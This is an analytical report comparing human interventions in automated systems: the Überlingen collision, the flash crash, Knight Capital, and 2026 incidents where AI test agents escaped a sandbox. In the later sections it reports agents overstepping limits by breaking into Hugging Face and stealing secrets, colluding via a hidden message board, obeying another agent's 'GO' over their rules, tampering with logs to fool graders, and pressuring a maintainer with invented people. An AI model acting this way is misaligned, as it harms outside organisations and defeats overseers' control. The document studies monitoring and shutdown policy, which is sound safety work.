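The same thing could happen with AI agents that divide a task. Suppose one agent copies a hospital's records to a new system and another deletes each old record a minute later, assuming the copy exists. If an overseer notices errors in the copies and pauses only the first agent, the second will delete records that have not been copied. Pausing both would be safe. Two debaters have no such joint plan, because each is trying to defeat the other. Questioning only one of them may still be unfair or distracting, but the Überlingen collision provides no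 evidence about that.

### The warning from Japan

An almost identical conflict had occurred in Japan 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines planes, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, were on crossing paths. According to the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, a trainee controller noticed the conflict but told the 747, instead of the DC-10, to descend. TCAS then advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's pilot kept descending, and the DC-10 descended too.

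The 747 and the DC-10 narrowly missed each other. Fullbrook (2002) puts the distance at 10 metres, while other accounts of the investigation give 20 to 60 metres vertically and more than 100 horizontally. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) reports that 100 people on the 747 were injured. Unlike the crews near Überlingen, the pilots could see each other well enough to act. Fullbrook reports that the DC-10's pilot pulled up while the 747's crew dived more steeply. The DC-10's pilot had been following his advisory correctly, but abandoning it helped save both aircraft.

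The controller's instruction was wrong from the start in Japan and reasonable but late in Zurich. In both cases, it was dangerous for one crew to follow the controller while the other followed TCAS. Investigators studied these two cases because they went badly, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often crews have followed a controller against TCAS without harm.

### Rules that allowed both answers

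Japan Airlines changed its procedures after the near-collision so that TCAS advisories took priority, but international rules were still unclear when the Tupolev took off. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, told pilots that its TCAS procedures did not limit their "best judgement and full authority". It also warned them not to manoeuvre against an advisory, but put the warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications.

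The Tupolev's manual described following controllers' instructions correctly, along with keeping a lookout, as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The Boeing's airline based its training on clearer American guidance. The FAA summarises the investigation as finding that both crews followed the procedures they had learned. That is generous to the Tupolev's crew, given the prohibition in their manual, but they had seconds to choose between two conflicting instructions.

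In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advisories even when a controller tells them otherwise. ICAO later gave TCAS precedence, as Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes. Because the rule is set in advance, a crew doesn't have to compare the controller's information with the computer's in half a minute. The rule also makes each crew's behaviour predictable to the other, which the TCAS plan depends on.

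In 2002, a rule already barred controllers from changing an aircraft's flight path after its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, until the pilot reported returning to the earlier clearance. The rule failed in Zurich because the controller never heard the pilot's report of the manoeuvre. The BFU therefore also recommended developing a way to send TCAS advisories automatically to controllers. An overseer of AI systems who is supposed to stay out during a critical step likewise needs a reliable signal that the step has begun.

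### When pilots should still depart from an advisory

BFU's proposed rule gives TCAS advisories precedence over the controller's instructions, except when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. For example, if TCAS advises a descent while another alarm warns that the ground is too close, the ground warning comes first. TCAS also gives no climb or descent advisories very near the ground. American guidance at the time allowed a further exception if the crew could definitely see the other aircraft and be sure of staying clear of it, which is hard at night.

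Even then, not following an advisory is different from manoeuvring against it. Under German guidance from 2000, pilots who decided not to follow an advisory were never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, because TCAS might be coordinating with another aircraft without their knowledge. A pilot who stays level gives up part of the planned separation but does not cancel the other crew's manoeuvre.

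TCAS also had a weakness. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advice if a crew did the opposite of what it advised, for example by telling the Boeing to climb after all. But it could do this only if the aircraft had already passed each other's height by more than 100 feet, among other conditions. The designers wanted to avoid frequent reversals, which could make pilots lose trust in the system. Near Überlingen, the two aircraft stayed less than 100 feet apart in height as they descended, so TCAS never reversed its advice.

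Before the accident, engineers had developed a correction known as CP 112, but it was not yet in use. Eurocontrol's simulation showed that it would have reversed the advice and produced enough separation, provided the Boeing's crew followed the new advice. A revised form became part of a later version, TCAS 7.1. The precedence rule makes crews less likely to break the plan, and if one does, the correction gives the other crew new advice for avoiding a collision.

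## Trading algorithms: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

The controller responsible for the aircraft near Überlingen had less than a minute to understand the conflict. In financial markets, programs at competing firms react to each other within thousandths of a second, too fast for anyone to follow and respond. Each program places or cancels buy and sell orders partly in response to the others, and these interactions determine the price.

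Most of these programs followed fixed rules that people had written, such as selling a set share of the market's volume, so they were not AI in today's sense. The cases involve real interventions in processes between automated systems, but they apply to AI systems only by analogy. Nobody can rerun a crash without the intervention to see what difference it made.

People are too slow to step in, so exchanges set rules in advance for when trading will pause, and computers apply them without any human decision on the day.

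### A selling loop among automated traders

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell to about 9% below the previous day's close and rebounded within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US trading in shares and futures, explained this "flash crash" in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, released that September.

The joint report traces the crash to the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

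High-frequency traders, firms whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of the contracts at first. They avoid building up large holdings, so they soon resold the contracts, often to each other. This raised the trading volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

Volume figures in CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the futures exchange's own account, show how strong this effect could be. From 2:30 to 2:35, about 14,800 contracts changed hands each minute, so the program's 9% target was about 1,300 a minute. From 2:40 to 2:45, volume was about 49,500 a minute, which raised the target to about 4,500. In the last seconds before the price low, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading but bought almost nothing on balance.

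This did not require any of the programs to malfunction, and an overseer who checked any one of them would have found it following its instructions. CME Group disputes that algorithms caused the fall in futures prices, but it published its account only four days after the crash and has an interest in defending its market.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's computers paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The pause guards against chains of *stop orders*, instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can lower the price enough to set off the next. If such a chain would push the price too far, the exchange stops completing trades, but traders can still enter, change or cancel orders.

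The E-Mini reached its lowest price of the day in the same second that the pause began. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon started to rise. According to the joint report, selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the pause.

The pause may have helped by preventing high-frequency traders from passing contracts to each other for five seconds. During that time they added no volume for the selling program to follow, and buy orders could accumulate. The joint report found that the program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the pause did not work by removing the original seller.

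But the timing alone is weak evidence that the pause caused the recovery. A pause triggered by a steep fall will often come near the bottom, when the fall was about to end anyway. Prices may have become low enough to attract buyers. Even CME Group says only that the pause "arguably" worked very well, and at a meeting of the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2010), its representative credited the pause with the recovery only "in part". FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee later agreed that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

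The five-second pause in E-Mini trading was also too short for people to investigate anything, unlike a day's hold on a suspicious payment. If it helped, it did so mainly by interrupting the interaction between the programs, so a brief pause may be useful even when it is too short for people to use.

### Pauses that covered only part of the market

Individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini had turned. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own rule for slowing trading in a share when the price moved sharply, but other exchanges could continue trading it. CME Group gives these times for three companies:

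| Company | NYSE slows trading | Lowest price | Time of lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | $67.98 | 2:45:47 |

Procter & Gamble and Accenture reached their lows 83 and 104 seconds after the NYSE slowed trading. Orders had moved to exchanges with fewer buyers, where Accenture sold for a cent. Like the instruction to one of the two aircraft near Überlingen, the intervention changed one part of a connected system while the rest kept operating. 3M's price, by contrast, had already recovered from its low when the NYSE slowed trading.

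According to the joint report, many trading firms' systems also paused automatically when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check whether the data were right and whether it was safe to continue. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers just when sellers needed them. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

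CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the SEC responded in June 2010 by approving rules requiring all US exchanges to simultaneously halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

### Knight Capital's missing update

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router cost it more than $460 million. The router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The main source is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

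Knight had been installing new code on the router's eight servers since 27 July. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete.

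The flag activated the new code on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

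### A repair that spread the fault

Knight's staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was understandable, because the trouble had begun on the new code's first day of use and reverting to an earlier version is a common repair. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so those seven servers now activated Power Peg too.

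The SEC concludes that the repair made the problem worse, but doesn't say when the staff attempted it or how much of the loss came afterwards. The case therefore shows how an improvised repair can fail, but not how much harm this one added or how often such repairs fail.

The repair was a form of steering and required a correct diagnosis, whereas to disconnect the router from the market, the staff needed to know only that something was seriously wrong. Senior staff had seen a large volume of positions building up when the market opened, so they knew there was a problem, though not what was causing it.

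A complete stop would have had drawbacks too. The router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and customers would have had to wait or send their orders elsewhere. Knight would also still have owned the shares it had bought by mistake. But the loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the fault continued. If it had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. With so much at stake, the staff didn't need much evidence to justify a stop, and they had strong evidence that something was wrong.

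### Why nobody stopped the router sooner

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. As losses grew, Knight's staff had to diagnose the fault while also deciding whether to disconnect the router.

Knight's staff had missed an earlier chance to catch the problem. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

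The monitoring display was little help either. It didn't show the limits on each account, so staff had to know them already, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't block any orders. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it harder to trace the source of the new ones.

An automatic limit could have stopped the trading long before the staff understood the fault. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

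The SEC's market access rule had required brokers to have such controls since 2011. The agency's press release, *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (2013), describes the case against Knight as the first under the rule, with a penalty of $12 million.

### When automatic halts made prices harder to find

Knight's experience suggests that a planned stop is better than a repair improvised under pressure. The events of 24 August 2015 are a harder test of this idea, because automatic pauses were widespread that day and many people thought they had made matters worse.

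By then, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down had replaced the halts of 2010. It sets a band around each share's recent price and blocks trades outside that band. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes.

Many of the pauses affected *exchange-traded funds*, or ETFs, which hold a collection of assets but trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by comparing the two. On that Monday they often couldn't, because prices were falling sharply and the NYSE, whose opening process is partly manual, was slow to start trading. SEC staff found that the exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45, according to the summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

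InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 trading halts on August 24. More than 80% involved ETFs and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. For almost an hour, one fund could trade for only 15 to 30 seconds at a time between halts, InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* reports.

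WisdomTree's *ETFs reflecting on August 24 one year on* argues that the repeated halts delayed agreement on what the shares were worth. WisdomTree sells ETFs and so has an interest in blaming the halts, but the argument is plausible because traders use trades in one fund to help value similar funds, and halting many of them removes that information. The fund industry's association, ICI, also complained that exchanges reopened trading differently, with some returning waiting orders to brokers and others keeping them.

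However, the halts were partly a symptom of volatility, which Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute to a surge in trading and a shortage of traders willing to take the other side. Without the halts, some funds might have fallen further. One day's events aren't enough to determine whether the halts did more harm than good.

### Faults in the triggers

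Some halts came from a flaw in how the system chose the first price of the day. If a share didn't trade in the opening auction, the system used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. Suppose a fund's shares are worth $48 when the market opens, but the only offer to buy is at $20 and the only offer to sell is at $50. The midpoint is $35. If the system allows only trades within 20% of that price, between $28 and $42, it blocks a trade at $48.

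In July 2016, the exchanges started using the previous closing price in these cases. In the example, the band would run from $40 to $60, and the trade could go ahead. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses fell by more than 75% after the change.

That figure overstates the improvement. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) found that some pauses had been replaced by periods in which the best offer to buy or sell lay outside the band, so nobody could accept it. Unlike a pause, such a period can last all day. From August 2014 to December 2016, an average of 141 such periods a day lasted at least five minutes, and in over three-quarters of these nobody traded.

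The exchange that lists a share can end such a period by pausing trading, but by November 2016 no exchange had done so, perhaps because a pause seemed pointless when hardly anyone was trading.

A separate rule that pauses the whole market did not take effect on 24 August because some of the prices it relied on were outdated. It would have stopped all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 had fallen 7%. The official index fell only 5.2%, partly because it used Friday's prices, by then three days old, for stocks that had not yet opened on the NYSE. A fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, and its holdings, valued at current prices, fell about 8%. Nobody knows whether a pause would have helped.

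Evidence over a longer period is more favourable to pre-set limits. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, short-lived price swings were less common under the plan than before there were any market-wide limits on individual shares. Other changes in the market between the two periods may explain part of the difference.

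Another advantage of pre-set rules is that people can correct them between crises. The exchanges studied the records of earlier halts and changed the opening price. They also agreed on more consistent procedures for halts, as Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports. Knight's staff, by contrast, had to find their mistake while the router was still trading.

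### The rules in 2026

Limit Up-Limit Down became permanent in April 2019, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*. During the regular trading day, the main US rules are:

| What the rule covers | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One share or fund | The market stays at the edge of the price band for 15 seconds | Trading in it pauses for at least five minutes on all exchanges |
| The whole market | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous close | All trading pauses for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
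| The whole market | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| One broker | An order would exceed the broker's pre-set credit or capital limits | The broker's controls must block the order |

The bands are usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for smaller ones, with wider bands for very cheap shares.

Longer trading hours are the next test. NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the NYSE, is due to start trading 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026, with temporary protections against sharp price moves, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026). In August, the SEC (2026) approved a plan to phase in price bands for overnight trading. The exchanges had argued that overnight conditions may increase the risk of sudden moves like the flash crash, as FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* reports.

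The trading programs of 2010 caused a crash without targeting the triggers for trading pauses, but AI systems may do so. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading systems could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, and that they might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. A market-wide pause could interrupt a wave of selling, but a system that knew the trigger could sell just before the price reached it, or push the price there on purpose.

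## The OpenAI agents that left their test environment in July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff had to decide whether to stop AI agents that, unlike the programs affected by the trading halts, did not follow fixed rules. While OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, the agents got out of their isolated test environment, communicated with each other without permission and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had seen warning signs about six weeks earlier, and had repaired the affected service and restarted the tests only days before the intrusion.

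This case is closer to the question than an air collision or a market crash because people intervened while AI agents were running. But it is a single case, and nobody can rerun it to see what an earlier stop would have changed. The account of what staff knew and did comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period leaves out the early warnings, the first repair and the final shutdown.

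### From the first signs to the shutdown

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, was also involved.

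In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. OpenAI's responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal software service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

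The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Staff opened a security incident the next day and found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had closed the flaw they knew about and brought a rebuilt service online. The rebuild also cleared the message board. The leaders of the response had not recognised that the board existed or that it was significant. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

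By 8 July, the agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Their last recorded action there was on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's later technical report.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had leaked. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials inside OpenAI, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. They found the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

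Completing the shutdown took much longer than beginning it. Staff had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July they believed they had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 29 July they found another version of the model still in light use and shut that down too.

### Stopping too late

OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. Hacking tests are supposed to produce suspicious activity, so an alert traced to one may have seemed innocent. But the responders had found agents communicating and reaching other systems, which the test did not call for. Under the stopping threshold, even a modest chance of harm to people outside the company justified pausing a test that OpenAI could repeat.

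This is easier to see in hindsight, because in June the responders had no example of agents from a test breaking into another company on this scale. Stopping one run might not have prevented the intrusion, since other runs used the same service, but it would have given staff time to ask what the agents were doing.

On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including access keys, and created a new administrator account. A stop within half an hour would have come before both. However, the responders did not connect the alert to ExploitGym until later, so at first they did not know which runs to stop. The agents had also been out of Hugging Face's systems for six days, so a faster response that afternoon could have protected only OpenAI.

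A preset limit on the effort allowed per task might have ended many of the runs before anyone noticed a problem. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most agents had already obtained the answers by cheating. They continued, in many cases for days, because they expected the grading program to check how they had found the answers, which OpenAI's version didn't do. However, a limit would also have weakened the measurement, since OpenAI was trying to find out what the models could do with a very large budget.

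### Restarting without a diagnosis

The response of 5 July was quick and fixed real faults, but it assumed that the trouble lay in the software service. OpenAI later found that the research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access were available, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common over one of the training runs behind the model. OpenAI believes that agents carried over a habit from exercises in which they were supposed to cooperate, and rebuilding the service could not remove that habit.

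By then, the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May and the responders of 27 June knew about it. In Endsley's terms, the company had perceived the sign, but the people leading the July response were not in a position to comprehend it. Clearing the board then removed the most visible evidence from the running service. The messages probably survived in the storage that staff had preserved, but someone would have had to know they were worth reading.

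OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the service on 6 July, after the rebuild. The failures were an encouraging sign that the repair had worked, but the attempts should have been worrying because something was still trying to get out. It is unclear from the report whether anyone noticed them at the time.

For Hugging Face, the restart mattered more than the slow reactions before it. If staff had stopped the run on 27 June, closed the same flaw and restarted two days later, the agents could have found another way out, as they did in July. If staff had reacted just as late but kept the evaluations off until they understood the message board, the intrusion of 11 July would probably not have happened. Knight Capital's staff also acted on a plausible but wrong diagnosis, but their router was still trading at the time. OpenAI's staff had paused the evaluations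 and could investigate, but they restarted too soon.

### What automation did on each side

OpenAI already had a tool suited to this problem. A *chain-of-thought monitor* is a model that reads the reasoning another model writes out as it works, looking for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI was using these monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. A safeguard that blocks an agent's actions changes what the test measures, but a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, so the purpose of the test didn't require leaving monitors off.

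OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But its researchers improved the monitor during the investigation to better detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so its success on that same incident is partly due to this tuning. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with the claim, and a monitor can catch almost any incident if it raises enough alarms.

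A correct alert helps only if someone acts on it. People received the 27 June alert two weeks before the intrusion and let the run continue.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's automated systems detected the intrusion. They use a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in security signals, and the combination of several signals revealed the compromise. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

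Detection was only partly successful, because the agents had been active for days before the security team cut them off. Summaries of Hugging Face's later report differ on what went wrong. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but nothing combined them into a serious alert during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system did combine the signals but then failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face's remedy fits the second version better. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and it changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

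SANS, a security training organisation, adds that each early sign was too weak to trigger an alert to staff. Such signs can justify a response together even when none does alone. Suppose an intrusion occurs on one day in a thousand, and an odd event is three times as likely during an intrusion as on a normal day. One such event raises the chance of an intrusion to only 0.3%, but five independent events raise it to about 20%, because each triples the odds. If missing an intrusion is 20 times as harmful as responding needlessly, a response is justified once the chance exceeds about 5%. A system that judges each event separately would therefore fail to alert staff when it should.

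### Unauthorised actions in the UK's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

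AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped as OpenAI's had. Like OpenAI, it had turned off some safeguards. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it.

The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

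| Alert | What staff did | Time from alert to stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | Advised that a stop was not required | No stop |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Took the affected service offline; evaluations resumed on 7 July | Same day |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| AISI, 28 July | Ended all runs | Within one hour |

AISI had far less to shut down, so the times don't show that its staff were better at responding. But a team can stop first and find out the extent of the problem afterwards, as AISI's staff did. They ended all the runs after finding one malicious act, then reviewed the full set over the following hours and days and counted 19.

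Before the alert, AISI, like OpenAI, had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI acknowledges that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. A maintainer outside the test stopped the malicious code by refusing to approve it. The maintainer was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the code could not enter the project without human approval. AISI found no resulting harm in its investigation, but it describes the margin in several cases as narrow.

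### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI has since changed how staff must respond when a monitor raises a severe alert, such as when an agent has crossed a critical security boundary. The system pages responders at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, someone has to make the case for carrying on, whereas on 27 June someone would have had to make the case for stopping. The rule also removes a judgement that staff made that day, when responders found real activity behind the alert, traced it to its source and decided that they could tolerate it. A severe alert that turns out to be real now leads to a pause even if staff think they understand it. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on which alerts count as severe, and OpenAI was still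 developing its severity levels in August.

Under the rule, staff would have had to pause the activity behind the 19 July alert by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But they would first have needed to know what to pause. OpenAI is therefore building tools that can halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task, which would let responders stop a whole group of runs before identifying the one at fault.

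AI agents can also do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials on the message board 26 minutes after their first confirmed extraction of its internal data. noze counts 7,677 actions that day, an average of 160 every half hour. The nuclear time rule has automation keep a plant safe while its operators think, whereas OpenAI's rule lets the agents keep working while its staff think. A half-hour delay is acceptable if the alert comes a day before any damage, as OpenAI believes it now would, but not if the alert comes at the same time as the breach.

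### The case for automatic shutdown

OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown and lesser ones to trigger milder responses.

The first step helps when staff are absent. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, as did most of the intrusion into Hugging Face. That may be a coincidence, and OpenAI doesn't blame staffing, but an automatic stop works equally well on any day. The first step would have made no difference on 27 June, because staff did respond. Only the second step, in which the system stops the run without consulting staff, would have overridden their advice.

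The main argument against automatic shutdown is that it may stop too much. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four AI models as security responders in simulated incidents where some of the evidence was hostile. Tech Trenches reports that GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode and had a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest figures, acting in 62.5% of episodes with a false-positive rate of 45%. *OpenSec* defines this rate as the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment action, not the share of actions that were wrong. All the models identified the real threat when they acted, and *OpenSec* locates the problem "in restraint, not detection".

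These were older models, and they had to choose what to contain. Deciding whether to end an evaluation is simpler, and a wrong decision does less damage. Isolating a working company server can interrupt customers, while ending a test run loses some data that OpenAI can collect again.

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how common real intrusions are. Tech Trenches reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which a model had compromised real organisations. Suppose a monitor catches every such run and raises a false alarm in one of every thousand others. It would stop those three runs and about 141 others. Automatic shutdown would then be worthwhile only if a missed intrusion did more than 47 times as much harm as a needless stop. That seems likely when the intrusion hits another company and the stop only means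 repeating one test, but less likely when the stop interrupts months of training.

In a set of tests like AISI's, the same monitor would raise ten justified alarms and probably no false ones. Automatic shutdown therefore makes the most sense for hacking tests with reduced safeguards, where real incidents are common and losing a run does little harm. In other settings, frequent unnecessary shutdowns could lead staff to make the monitor less sensitive or switch it off.

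An automatic system also has to work when the agents interfere with it. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents had run a large project to fool the grading program by tampering with the logs of their own actions. The secrets agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A shutdown system could fail if it depends on records or credentials the agents can reach, so it needs its own records and its own way to cut off their access.

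### Why people should authorise a restart

Restarting a run safely, unlike stopping it, requires knowing what went wrong, and an automatic check can easily miss the problem. On 7 July, a program could have confirmed that the rebuilt service was working, the known flaw was closed and recent attempts to reach outside addresses had failed. It would then have approved the restart, as people did.

Requiring human approval is not enough either, since people made the July decision. The person who approves a restart needs an explanation of the agents' behaviour, a list of repairs, and accounts from everyone who has seen earlier signs. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause or end an activity and who may approve restarting it. In its August report, OpenAI did not name those people or specify what evidence they would need.

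OpenAI became much more cautious after 19 July. It now decides separately whether to resume each type of work, and it did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. Those costs will create pressure to restart, which is a reason to give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule.

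Permission to restart must also reach the agents through a channel they can't write to. During the intrusion, one agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

A few trial runs without a problem would not prove much either. If a problem occurs in 10 of every 122 runs, as it did in AISI's tests, staff would have to watch 36 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes the runs are independent, but in both incidents later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. A small trial may therefore miss a problem that appears once the full evaluation has resumed.
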